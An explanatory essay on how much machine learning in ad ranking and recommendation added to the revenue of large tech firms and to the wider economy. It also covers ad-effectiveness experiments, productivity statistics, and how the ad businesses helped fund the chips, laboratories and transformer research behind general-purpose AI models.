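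A revenue gain of a few percent raises these firms' profits by a larger percentage, because it costs them little beyond the engineers and computers behind the model. A 4% fall in Google's 2021 ad revenue would have been $8.4 billion. If costs had stayed the same, this would have cut operating income in Google's main business, which Alphabet reports as $91.9 billion for that year, by about 9%.

### What the firms spent

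A company that spends money on machine learning expects to earn at least that much from it, so the spending gives a rough idea of the gain that managers expected. Company accounts do not report this spending separately. In 2021 Alphabet spent $31.6 billion on research and development and $24.6 billion on capital investment, which it says was mostly for servers, data centers and other technical infrastructure. It mentions machine learning as one use of the servers but gives no amount. Meta spent $24.7 billion on research and development and $19.2 billion on capital investment. The two companies' spending in these categories, for all purposes, came to about $100 billion.

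Spending on machine learning for ads and recommendations must have been far less than $100 billion. Some of the $100 billion is counted twice, because research spending includes depreciation on equipment the firms had bought earlier. Much of the rest paid for other things, such as data centers for Google's cloud business and Meta's virtual-reality headset division, which lost $10.2 billion in 2021. If machine learning for ads and recommendations made up a tenth of the total, it would be $10 billion, and a third would be $33 billion. Either figure would fit the lower counterfactual estimates, and the firms' accounts don't show which is closer.

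Gupta and colleagues report that recommendation models took about 79% of the computing that a Facebook production data center spent on AI inference, which means running trained models. Three types of recommendation model accounted for up to 65%. Looking up rows in embedding tables took nearly 15%, four times as much as convolutional networks, the standard kind for images, and 20 times as much as recurrent networks, which were then common for language. Most of the inference computing therefore went to predicting which items people would click on, even though Facebook was famous for its research on images and language.

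This 79% is a share of AI inference, not of all computing, so it cannot be multiplied by Meta's investment to find how much went to recommendation models. Suppose a company has $10 billion worth of servers. Recommendation models use $1.6 billion worth if AI inference takes a fifth of server time, and $4 billion worth if it takes half. The paper does not give AI inference's share of server time. Facebook ran these models on several generations of ordinary Intel processors, which could also run other software, so even its purchase records would not show how many it bought for AI.

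Firms also base spending on expected returns, which may not materialize. In February 2022, Meta planned to raise its capital investment to between $29 billion and $34 billion that year, partly because of a "significant increase" in investment in AI and machine learning. The plan shows that Meta's managers, who had internal test results, believed the investment would bring returns, but not how large those returns were.

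### The replies to Altair's question

The replies to Altair's question of April 2022 concerned the same difficulty. The reply that rejected his premise came from the essayist Gwern Branwen. Besides recommendations, search results and ads, he also listed other things that deep learning does on a smartphone, such as recognizing the owner's face to unlock it, transcribing calls, translating web pages and forecasting traffic. He thought Altair had overlooked these uses because the companies had improved services that people already used.

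John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that Gwern's conclusion was probably right but that many of the examples were exaggerated. He accepted the examples of speech transcription, translation and synthetic voices. But he supposed that engineers used deep learning in only a few parts of recommendation and ad systems, and called it "a marginal value add within a larger system, not the backbone". Developers at Google had also told him that a campaign there to design apps around AI had failed because most models did badly on anything unlike their training data, and an app needed a conventional fallback for when they went wrong.

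Wentworth made one claim about how the systems work and another about how much deep learning adds to them. Facebook is a counterexample to the first, because Gupta and colleagues write that deep networks did most of the ranking there by 2019, with simpler methods helping to narrow down the candidates. Google's unpaid search results fit his description better, since nearly all the signals were still hand-crafted. He was closer to the truth on the second claim, because a deep network can do all of the ranking and still bring in only a few percent more revenue than the logistic regression it replaced.

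A practitioner at another large company gave a similar number. This person wrote that most internet applications of AI involved recommendation, ranking and classification. Large language models were helping with these, but after adaptation to the company's own data they often beat a well-trained classical model such as logistic regression by only 1 or 2%, which the practitioner said was still a lot of revenue. On $355 billion, 1 to 2% is $3.6 billion to $7.1 billion a year. The remark was one person's impression and was specifically about language models.

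Another commenter defended Altair, arguing that he had not called deep learning worthless and had only said that its value seemed small next to the research achievements. The commenter added that everybody used algorithmic recommendations, but they felt no better than those Netflix and Amazon had offered ten years earlier. Gwern answered that customers have no way to know whether recommendations have improved, and that when companies do report lifts, the implied revenue gains are large. He also pointed out that technology shares had been the most profitable sector to own over the past decade. Someone replied that cloud computing, mobile phones, the digitization of other industries and faster chips had all come in the same period, so it was unclear how much of the gain came from deep learning.

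Gwern responded that if deep learning had improved everything behind the scenes, the world would look just as it does now. It would also look this way if deep learning had added 3% and smartphones had accounted for most of the rest, so large profits and rising share prices are weak evidence for either side. Gwern's stronger point is that customers are poor judges of the improvement, because small yearly gains add up and few users would remember what a service was like ten years earlier. The experiments that measure the improvement belong to the companies.

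Other replies tried to explain why the AI products that Altair had hoped for did not exist yet. One explanation was that most products need to be reliable, whereas an ad system only needs to be better than the one before it. A refrigerator that works 90% of the time is useless, but an ad that a user ignores does almost no harm. Gwern blamed a shortage of graphics processors and of people who could apply deep learning, along with large companies' fear of bad publicity. He also thought that new inventions always start by replacing a part in an existing product, and only later lead to products that could not exist without them.

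### What only the firms could settle

The published evidence shows that machine learning accounts for a nontrivial share of the $355 billion, but not most of it. Firms repeatedly measured gains of several percent from new models and went on to use them for most of their traffic. But Google and Yahoo were already earning billions from search ads in 2005 with crude methods, and much of the growth after that came from more users, the spread of phones and larger advertising budgets.

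A company could narrow the range with a long-term holdback, an experiment that keeps a small random group of users on an old system for years. Google could show 1% of its users ads ranked by bids and plain click counts, with no learned model. It would also need to split each advertiser's budget between this group and everyone else. If the simple system earned 20% less, the experiment would cost Google about $420 million a year at its 2021 ad revenue, and advertisers would complain. A comparison with an older model would cost less, and Google may already have records from many such comparisons. It also knows how much revenue each change to the auction added, which would help separate the effect of price increases from that of better predictions.

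Even a perfect experiment inside Google would show only what Google's revenue would be without machine learning while Facebook and Amazon still had it. Measuring what machine learning added to the whole industry's revenue would require all the large platforms to turn it off for some of their users at the same time.

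## Did this make the economy richer, or move money between firms?

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of a country's output, adds up final goods and services, mostly things people buy for their own use. Advertising is mostly an intermediate good, meaning that a business buys it to make or sell something else. Statisticians don't count it separately because the price of the final product already includes it.

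Suppose a shoe company sells $100 worth of shoes and pays Google $10 of that for ads. GDP rises by $100. If neither firm buys anything else, statisticians assign $10 of this to Google and $90 to the shoe company. If Google then raises its prices and the company pays $12 for the same ads, GDP still rises by $100. Google's revenue is 20% higher, but the company hasn't made any more shoes. Better targeting might bring in new customers and raise shoe sales to $110, but those customers probably spend $10 less on something else. When most people who want a job have one, the workers who make the extra shoes also come from other firms.

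Advertising can still make a country richer. People may find products that suit them better, new companies may reach buyers they would otherwise have missed, and sellers may have to cut prices when shoppers can easily compare them. But the size of these gains has no fixed relation to what Google charges for ads.

Some of this income does count as final output. A Netflix subscription is a household purchase, although a household that drops cable television to pay for it is also moving money between firms. Ads that Google and Meta sell to foreign companies count as American exports, and both firms earned more than half of their 2021 revenue abroad. For the world economy, though, those ads are an intermediate good.

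The sums are also small next to the world economy. On the rough guess that machine learning accounted for 10 to 30% of the three big firms' ad revenue in 2021, it brought in $36 billion to $107 billion, when world output was about $97 trillion. Even if all of that had been new output, it would have raised world output by only 0.04 to 0.11%, which an economy growing at 2.8% a year adds in five days to two weeks.

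### Advertising's share of GDP

If digital ads mostly replaced other ads, total ad spending should not have grown faster than the economy. The American record fits this. Robert Coen's annual estimates for the advertising agency McCann-Erickson work out to about 1.9% of GDP in 1980, 2.2% in 1990 and 2.4% in 2000. By 2007, when Google was already earning more than $16 billion a year from ads, the share was back at about 1.9%. A World Bank blog post gives a later total of $173 billion a year, which was roughly 1.1% of GDP in the early 2010s. Part of this last drop is due to a difference in definitions, since Coen included direct mail and the cost of producing the ads.

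In 2021 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, counted $189 billion of digital advertising in the United States. With television, radio, print and billboards included, the total was roughly 1.25% of GDP. So advertising's share of GDP probably recovered a little while Google and Facebook were adopting deep learning, but it remained far below its level in 2000.

Newspapers were the most visible losers. The Pew Research Center estimates that their advertising revenue in the United States fell from $49.4 billion in 2005 to $8.8 billion in 2020. Over the same years, digital advertising revenue rose from $12.5 billion to $139.8 billion, according to the Interactive Advertising Bureau. If every dollar newspapers lost had gone online, that would explain $40.6 billion of the $127.3 billion rise, or a little under a third. The rest came from other media such as magazines and telephone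 directories, from growth in the economy, and from businesses that had not advertised before.

Some of the revenue that newspapers lost went to no other firm, because the website Craigslist took over much of their classified ad business and let people post most ads for free. Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that this saved advertisers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Craigslist did not need click prediction to do this, so machine learning explains only part of the collapse in newspaper advertising. The lost revenue had also paid for reporters, and ad totals don't measure that loss.

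Advertising's share of GDP measures what businesses spend on ads, but it is a poor measure of what they get for the money. If targeting doubled the effect of every ad, companies might keep their budgets the same and reach better-suited customers. To find out whether that happened, researchers need experiments that measure how ads affect sales.

### Did the ads work?

The best-known experiments took place at eBay, a large buyer of search ads. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, first tested ads on searches that included the company's name. In 2012 eBay stopped buying these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Almost everyone who would have clicked on an ad clicked on eBay's free link instead, and the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

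Ordinary marketing reports can credit ads with sales that would have happened anyway. Suppose 60 people search for "ebay lamp" and click on the ad, and 20 of them buy a lamp. The report counts 20 sales from the ad, but without it, the same 60 people would have clicked on the free link just below, and the same 20 would have bought a lamp.

The researchers then tested ads on searches that didn't include the company's name, such as a search for a used guitar. eBay switched off its Google ads in some regions of the United States and compared sales there with sales in the others. The ads influenced people who were new to eBay or rarely used it. But most of the money went on clicks by frequent customers, who would have bought anyway, so on average eBay lost an estimated 63 cents on each dollar, with wide uncertainty. Standard statistical methods applied to the same data had suggested returns of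 over 1,000%.

This matters for judging machine learning, because a click predictor would accurately rate eBay's ad very highly on a search for "ebay lamp". The ad would win the auction, and eBay would pay Google without changing what anybody buys. Automated bidding has the same weakness, because it bids more for people who are likelier to buy. Suppose 10% of a shop's regular customers will buy this week with or without an ad, while 1% of another group will buy without an ad and 3% with one. A system that predicts purchases bids more than three times as much to reach the regulars. For every 1,000 people reached in each group, the platform can report 100 sales among the regulars, none of which the ad caused, and 30 in the other group, of which the ad caused 20.

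eBay was unusual in being known to almost every shopper and in having the staff to run such experiments. Most advertisers cannot measure their returns with any precision, as Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, found from 25 field experiments with American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, and together they covered $2.8 million of digital advertising. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could not tell a healthy profit from a heavy loss.

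An ad's return is hard to measure because purchases vary far more from person to person than any ad could change them. Lewis and Rao often found that the standard deviation of sales per person was ten times the average. Suppose a retailer's customers spend $7 each on average over a campaign, with a standard deviation of $70, and half of each sale is profit. An ad that costs 14 cents per person has to raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even. If a million people see the ad and another million don't, the standard error of the difference between the groups is $70 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 10 cents. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 19 cents either way. That is nearly 10 cents of profit on a 14-cent ad, so the measured return could be off by 69 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing this to 10 points would take about 48 million people in each group. Lewis and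 Rao estimate that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks.

These results weaken the common argument that advertisers would not pay Google and Facebook so much unless the ads worked, because most advertisers have no good way to tell whether their ads work. The ads may still have worked, since an interval 100 points wide includes large gains as well as large losses.

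There is also evidence that ads are profitable for some firms. AdExchanger's *How Often Does Advertising Really Pay Off* discusses a University of Chicago study of television ads for 288 brands. At least 11.2% of the brands had a statistically significant positive return in the long run. More than two thirds had a positive return at some point in the calculations, but that is a low bar.

The most relevant test of advertising by small businesses was on Yelp, a review site for restaurants and other local firms. Weijia Dai, Hyunjin Kim and Michael Luca gave more than 7,000 of about 18,000 restaurants, chosen at random, free search advertising for three months. Views of their Yelp pages rose by 25%, requests for directions by 18%, calls by 13% and visits to the restaurants' own websites by 9%. The effects disappeared as soon as the ads stopped, and the researchers calculated that the ads would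 have paid for themselves on average. A little-known restaurant has more to gain from ads than eBay because fewer people would have found it without them. Cheap, targeted ads also let a shop reach a thousand likely customers without paying for a newspaper page that 100,000 people see.

Even so, some of the advertised restaurants' gain probably came from nearby competitors. The experiment measured the effect on each restaurant and could not show whether people in the area ate out more. An ad can therefore be a good investment for the business that buys it and still add little to the economy's output.

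### What free services are worth to their users

Advertising also pays for free services such as Google and Facebook, whose value GDP largely leaves out. Because users pay nothing, statisticians have no price to record, and they mostly count these services through the ads, as a cost to other firms. Economists estimate the services' value to users as consumer surplus, which is what a service is worth to a person minus what the person pays, so the surplus from a free service equals its whole value.

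Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) estimated how much online services are worth to their users through choice experiments with tens of thousands of Americans. Each participant chose between keeping a type of service and giving it up for a year in return for a randomly chosen sum. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the sum at which half of people would give the service up. It was about $17,500 for all search engines and about $320 for social media. Most choices were hypothetical, and few people have gone a year without a search engine, so the search estimate is especially uncertain.

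In the Facebook experiments, some participants actually lost access and received the money. The median amount people required to give up Facebook for a month was about $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017. Twelve months at either rate comes to more than the $320 for a year without any social media. The samples differed, and people may value a year at less than twelve separate months, but the discrepancy shows how rough such figures are.

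Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people do leave. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users shortly before the 2018 midterm elections and paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median participant asked for about $100, or $1,300 at a yearly rate. Those who left gained about an hour a day and spent some of it watching television and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarized political views and reported well-being that was slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations. Afterward they used Facebook less than the control group did and asked for up to 14% less to deactivate again. The researchers concluded that people overestimate what Facebook is worth to them, perhaps out of habit, though even the lower valuation was large.

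People may also value a network only because everybody else is on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. The students wanted payment to quit by themselves, but on average they would have paid to have everyone at their university, including themselves, quit. A choice experiment that covers only quitting by oneself will show a benefit even if users would be happier without the network.

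These experiments all compare having a service with not having it, so none of them isolates machine learning. A person who gives up search engines for a year loses the index of web pages, the links and the hand-tuned signals as well as the learned ones. Before 2015, Google search used none of the deep learning systems, and people already relied on it heavily. Nobody has measured how much of the $17,500 comes from learned ranking, but if it were just 1%, it would be worth $175 a year to the median American, more than half of what that person would accept to give up social media.

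Lee and Musolff (2023), in *Entry Into Two-Sided Markets Shaped By Platform-Guided Search*, come closer to measuring the effect of the software itself. They studied the Amazon algorithm that recommends one seller's offer when several sell the same product, and estimate that 34% of shoppers consider only that offer. Because the algorithm strongly favors low prices, a seller who raises a price by 1% loses about 11% of sales, compared with 8% without recommendations. Under the standard formula for a seller's most profitable price, a product that costs $10 to supply would sell for $11.00 with recommendations and $11.43 without them.

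As a result, shoppers pay less and buy more often. But most of the 43 cents is a transfer from sellers to shoppers, and lower profits give new sellers less reason to join. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and Musolff found that reduced entry mostly offset the gains in the long run. A company could also favor low prices with a hand-written rule, so even these gains may owe little to machine learning.

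### Why productivity growth stayed low

If machine learning had made the economy much richer, it should have shown up in productivity, or output per hour of work. US productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to Syverson (2026). That is about half the rate of 1995 to 2004, even though deep learning took over image recognition and much of the ad business in the 2010s.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) considered four explanations for why productivity growth was slow despite advances in AI. The hopes for AI might be false. The gains might be real but missing from the statistics, as with free search. They might go to a few firms at the expense of others, while rivals waste resources fighting over the same gains. Or they might take years to arrive. Advertising partly fits the third explanation, since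 companies bid against one another for the same customers and some win business that another firm would have had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless judged delay to be the biggest factor. Most companies have to retrain staff, collect data and redesign how they work before they benefit from a new technology.

*The Productivity J-Curve*, by the same economists, models how such delays distort the statistics. Suppose 100 employees produce $10 million a year, or $100,000 each. Then 10 of them spend a year redesigning the company's work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Accountants still count all 100 employees but record nothing for the redesign, so measured productivity drops to $90,000. If the redesign is worth $1 million, true productivity has not changed. Later the company produces $11 million, and measured productivity jumps by 22%. That exaggerates the improvement, because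 the redesign is a form of capital, like a new building, and the statistics omit it. Measured productivity dips before it rises, like a letter J. Syverson writes that the understatement can last well over a decade for some technologies.

A theory that predicts weak figures first and strong figures later is hard to refute during the weak phase. Data on individual firms provide a better test, and they are mixed. *Productivity Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, a set of slides by He (2022), reports that investment in AI rose from $7.6 billion in 2010 to $48 billion in 2018. It finds no effect of AI investment on the productivity of individual firms, though the firms did grow by creating new products.

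Evidence from American factories gives some support to the J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, found that productivity fell significantly after factories adopted AI, and that early adopters that survived this period then had stronger growth. The losses were not just an accounting effect, because the factories had more unfinished goods in stock and were buying robots and cutting jobs. But in a survey of about 28,500 plants reported in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), only 22.8% reported any use of AI as of 2021, and the share was far lower when weighted by how intensively they used it.

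*Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), a chapter by the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan, identifies two large-scale commercial uses of AI: engines that match consumers with products, and user interfaces. They brought in hundreds of billions of dollars without machines taking over tasks that people had been doing. People had never chosen the ad for each of billions of page views by hand, so the software saved no wages. Where AI did replace labor, it did so through whole systems. An online shop with recommendations, a warehouse and delivery vans can take business from high-street shops with sales assistants, although the recommendation software doesn't do any assistant's job. Shoppers choose it as much for its range and convenience as for its costs.

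On this account, the gains came from redesigning services in a narrow set of industries, mostly consumer marketing and distribution, so they were never likely to raise total output much. At an August 2024 panel, transcribed in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Bresnahan called the use of AI in the United States "extremely deep and extremely narrow". He counted a couple of dozen companies with impressive commercial applications, led by Meta and Alphabet, and said about 6% of American companies had an AI application that their management knew of. In his view, choosing ads was the prediction problem most valuable to private companies, but not the one he would have tackled first to increase growth.

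He also explained why those companies were first. They were large, successful and almost entirely digital before they used AI, so they already had the data and could act on a prediction within milliseconds. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, argues that every route to wider use requires other companies to go through their own digital transformation. (GPT here means general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer.) At the same panel, Carol Corrado of the Conference Board, a business research group, gave another reason, which is that a competitor can copy the software almost for free but has to collect its own data from the start. A method for ranking ads on Facebook is therefore of little use to a hospital or a building firm.

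Bresnahan and Brynjolfsson agree that adoption requires costly changes inside companies. Bresnahan is less confident that the changes will come, because he thinks they depend on further inventions that may stall. His account also fits the ad business better. The J-curve, with its long dip before the payoff, describes other companies better than Google and Facebook, which could put a better click predictor to work and measure the extra income within weeks.

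Productivity has since picked up. Syverson reports growth of about 2.2% a year from mid-2022, which would leave GDP per person 7% higher after a decade than 1.5% growth would. He doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because AI investment was still small at the time and Americans had begun changing jobs and founding businesses more often during the pandemic. Sectors that used more AI by 2025 contributed more to the acceleration, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. Excluding retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite low AI adoption, makes the relationship more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against simply ignoring that sector.

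Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 through 2029, and wrote early in 2026 that the economy was entering a "harvest phase". Andrew McAfee, who has written books with him, describes the bet in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. McAfee also reports Daniel Rock's opinion that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning and deep learning of the 2010s, because generative AI is still too new. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Rock helped found a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, so they have a commercial interest in this view.

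The timing fits Rock's idea reasonably well, since a lag of about a decade would make the gains of the 2010s show up in the figures now. But few companies outside the technology industry were using machine learning seriously by 2021, which weakens the idea. Google, Facebook and Amazon had already been benefiting from it for years, so gains that began in 2022 would have to come mainly from other firms.

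## What did this business contribute to general-purpose AI?

Even if advertising did little for total output, it paid for many of the chips, laboratories and ideas behind the general-purpose models of the 2020s. But Google and Facebook would have earned most of their profits without machine learning, so the chips that Google bought with ad money didn't depend on click prediction.

### Chips

Most large neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia developed these chips for video games, before any advertising company asked for them. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success led most of the field to take up deep learning.

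Google hired the AlexNet researchers in 2013. Cade Metz, a technology reporter, writes in *Genius Makers* that Google ordered 40,000 Nvidia GPUs in about 2014 for $130 million, or $3,250 each. The order equaled 0.2% of Google's revenue that year and nearly 3% of Nvidia's. Google did not publish how it divided the chips among its projects. The ad model its engineers had described in 2013 contained no neural network, so click prediction was probably not the main reason for the order.

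The origin of Google's own chip is better documented. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would have to double its data centers to run the speech-recognition networks. According to a 2017 paper by Norman Jouppi and colleagues, this forecast led Google to build the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it designed and put to work in 15 months. The core of a TPU multiplies large tables of numbers, which is most of the work in any neural network.

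Jouppi and colleagues also reported how the chips were used in July 2016. Plain layered networks accounted for 61% of use, and one of the two main ones was RankBrain, from Google's search results. Networks for sequences, including part of Google Translate, accounted for 29%, and networks of the type used for images, including one from AlphaGo, for 5%. Search ranking was therefore a major early use, but speech was the reason for building the chip. They did not name an advertising model among the six they tested.

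The first TPU could only run networks that engineers had trained elsewhere. Later versions could also train networks, and Google trains its Gemini language models on them. In 2022, according to a later paper by Jouppi and colleagues, recommendation models made up about a quarter of TPU training, and transformers, the type of network behind language models, made up more than half. By then Google had added small units to the chip that look up rows in embedding tables. These units made recommendation models five to seven times faster while using about 5% of the chip's area and power. Language models gain little from these units but benefit from nearly everything else on the chip.

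At Meta, recommendations are linked more directly to general-purpose AI. In 2019 Meta was still running its recommendation models on ordinary Intel processors. Reuters reported in 2023 that Meta had abandoned an in-house chip and placed orders worth billions of dollars with Nvidia in 2022, when investors were already complaining about its spending. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked how Meta had known to buy the Nvidia chips.

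Zuckerberg answered that the reason was Reels, the short-video format. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from people and pages that a user followed, which gave the software thousands of candidates to choose from. When Meta began recommending videos from strangers, the number rose to hundreds of millions. Meta did not have enough GPUs to catch up with TikTok as quickly as he wanted. He decided to order what Reels and the feeds needed, and then "let's also double that", in case Meta needed them for something it could not yet foresee. He expected that to involve training large models, probably for content.

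In the same interview, Zuckerberg presented Llama 3, a new family of language models, and said that Meta had built two clusters of 22,000 or 24,000 GPUs for training its big models. He called the doubling a very good decision in retrospect, but did not say that chips from the 2022 order trained Llama. Some of them probably did, because Patel was asking about the same type of chip, Nvidia's H100. Zuckerberg also had a reason to make a two-year-old purchase look farsighted, although he said the decision came from having fallen behind.

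Fortune (2024) reported that Meta planned to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of that year. Two clusters of 24,000 make up about a seventh of these. Zuckerberg said that much of the rest trained models for Reels and the feeds, or ran finished models for billions of users. Meta could therefore start on large language models with chips, data centers and engineers that it needed for recommendations anyway. This is the clearest case in which recommendation itself, not just ad profits, helped a company build general-purpose AI.

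### Laboratories and the transformer

Ad profits also paid for research with no immediate use. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and in 2019 DeepMind reported a loss of £477 million (roughly $610 million), under half a percent of Google's advertising revenue that year. Most of DeepMind's income came from other Alphabet companies, so it did not need to sell anything to outsiders.

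Facebook set up its own laboratory, FAIR, at the end of 2013. Zuckerberg told Patel that he had not thought of it as a product, but had expected work toward general intelligence to produce innovations that would improve everything the company did. Other managers were less interested in general intelligence. Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of AI until the summer of 2022, called AGI "technobabble" that distracted people from more concrete problems, according to Fortune.

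FAIR's largest contribution to other companies may have been software. In early 2017 its researchers released PyTorch, a free set of tools for building and training neural networks. OpenAI adopted it as its standard in January 2020, four months before publishing GPT-3, a predecessor of the language models in ChatGPT. OpenAI could have used other tools, including one from Google, so PyTorch made its work easier but wasn't essential to it.

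The transformer is a stronger link. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in June 2017 in the paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once, so a company can spread the work over many GPUs and train much larger models. It gives each word a list of numbers and updates the list with a weighted average of the other words' lists, using weights computed from dot products. In "the animal didn't cross the street because it was tired", the list for "it" can draw heavily on the list for "animal".

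"Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017 as a model for translation. The largest model in the paper trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. A university could have afforded that, though the experiments that led up to it must have used far more. Google's main contribution was to pay good researchers to work on translation, a service it gives away, and it also let them publish. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, in 2018.

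Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues in Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal used attention for translation in 2014, so the idea did not start at Google or in advertising. Alibaba's Deep Interest Network of 2017 borrowed the technique from translation research. It gives more weight to a leather handbag in a shopper's history when the ad is for a handbag. At that time, more ideas were moving from language research to advertising than the other way.

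### The laboratories without advertising

OpenAI and Anthropic are the main evidence against a large role for advertising, because neither company sold advertising while it built the models that made it famous. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with pledges from wealthy donors. In 2019 it received $1 billion from Microsoft, which earns most of its money from software and cloud computing, and in 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

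Ad money was probably not the scarce resource in developing general-purpose AI. Google had invented the transformer, had its own chips, and in 2019 earned more from ads every three days than the $1 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. Yet OpenAI came first with ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google hurried to respond. One possible reason is that Google had a profitable search engine and so had more to lose from a chatbot that gives false answers.

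OpenAI and Anthropic still depended indirectly on advertising companies. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of the AlexNet researchers Google had hired. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worked at Google and before that at Baidu, China's largest search engine, which also earns most of its money from ads. In 2017 Baidu researchers published some of the earliest evidence that neural networks' errors fall predictably as the training data grow, based on tests in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition.

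Money from advertising companies came later. By the end of 2023, Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon up to $4 billion, although much of Amazon's profit comes from cloud computing. Google's stake in Anthropic has since become large enough to affect the results of its parent company, Alphabet. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), and CNBC attributed the loss to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

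General-purpose models would probably still have arrived without the advertising companies, but later. Nvidia had its gaming business, academics had the attention mechanism, and Microsoft had the money. Nobody can measure the delay, but a few years seems more plausible to me than a few months or several decades, because many groups were trying to get around the bottleneck that the transformer removed.

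### How click models differ from language models

Click predictors and chatbots learn from different data, so engineers at an ad company in 2019 could not have turned their click predictor into a chatbot by making it larger. An advertising company's data also do not transfer well. A record that a 41-year-old clicked on ad 93242 is useless to any other company, and to the same company once the campaign ends, while a page explaining how volcanoes form stays useful for decades and anyone can train a model on it.

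Recommendation models and language models also use memory differently. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and uses nearly all of them each time it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each prediction, the click predictor that Facebook tested on the Criteo data looks up one row in each of 26 embedding tables. If each row holds 64 numbers, it reads 1,664 numbers from tables that may hold 10 billion. A recommendation model therefore needs a lot of memory and fast access to scattered places in it, while a language model needs a lot of arithmetic.

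The largest difference is in the training goal. A click predictor learns from a yes or a no. If 2% of ad views lead to a click, the answer to whether one particular view did is worth only 0.14 bits of information on average:

−(0.02 × log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.14

GPT-3 predicts every token in a document, choosing each from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Identifying one token out of 50,000 with no clues takes log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits of information. Improving a click predictor only requires knowing more about clicks, but predicting text well requires grammar, facts and some reasoning, because the next token may complete a proof or name a capital city.

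This difference limits what the record before 2022 can show about scaling, which means improving a model by making it and its training data larger. Advertising models grew mainly by adding rows to their tables of users and ads. In 2024 Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta wrote that most such models fail to improve with more computing power. The ad companies' experience with predicting clicks therefore gave no reason to expect a model like GPT-3.

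### Language-model methods in recommendation

Since 2023 ideas have mostly moved from language models to recommendation. Zhai and colleagues addressed the scaling problem with HSTU, a design that processes a user's history the way a language model processes text. The history might show that the user watched a cooking video to the end, skipped a football clip, then liked another cooking video. Given the next video, the model predicts what the user will do with it. It can also predict the next video itself, which produces a list of candidates to recommend.

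The older method treated each showing of a video as a separate training example, so the software had to process the user's history again each time. HSTU can learn from every step of a long history in a single pass, as a language model learns from every word of a page. The researchers used the computation this saved to train much larger networks. Quality improved steadily, following a power law, as they increased the training computation a thousandfold. Such a curve lets a company estimate how much another $100 million of GPUs would improve quality, and estimates like this persuaded the language-model laboratories to spend so much.

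HSTU models had up to 1.5 trillion parameters, but nearly all of them were in embedding tables. Kirill Khrylchenko and colleagues at Yandex, the Russian search company, pointed out in 2025 that the largest sequence-reading part in Zhai's work had only about 176 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. They trained a sequence-reading model with a billion parameters and used it on a music service.

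In 2025 the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou went further with OneRec, which replaces the two stages of a system like YouTube's with one model. Software first gives each video a short code, with similar videos getting similar codes. In the original version, a code had three parts with 8,192 possible values each, or about 550 billion combinations. The model recommends a video by generating its code, much as a chatbot generates a word. Kuaishou also trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people prefer. Language-model developers use the same method to make chatbots helpful.

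Meta applied similar thinking to ads. In December 2024 it announced Andromeda, a larger neural network for the stage that cuts tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, which runs on new Nvidia chips. In 2025 it introduced GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, which it trained on thousands of GPUs, as it would a large language model. GEM is too slow to score every ad while a page loads, so Meta uses it to train smaller models. If a user ignored an ad, the log records only a zero, but GEM might estimate that this user had a 3% chance of clicking. A small model trained on both numbers learns more from each view.

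| System | Company | Reported gain in live use |
|---|---|---|
| HSTU | Meta | 12.4% in an engagement measure |
| Khrylchenko and colleagues' model | Yandex | 2.26% more listening time, 6.37% higher chance of a like |
| OneRec | Kuaishou | 0.54% and 1.24% more time spent in its two apps |
| Andromeda | Meta | 8% higher ad quality for selected groups of ads |
| GEM | Meta | 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook's feed |

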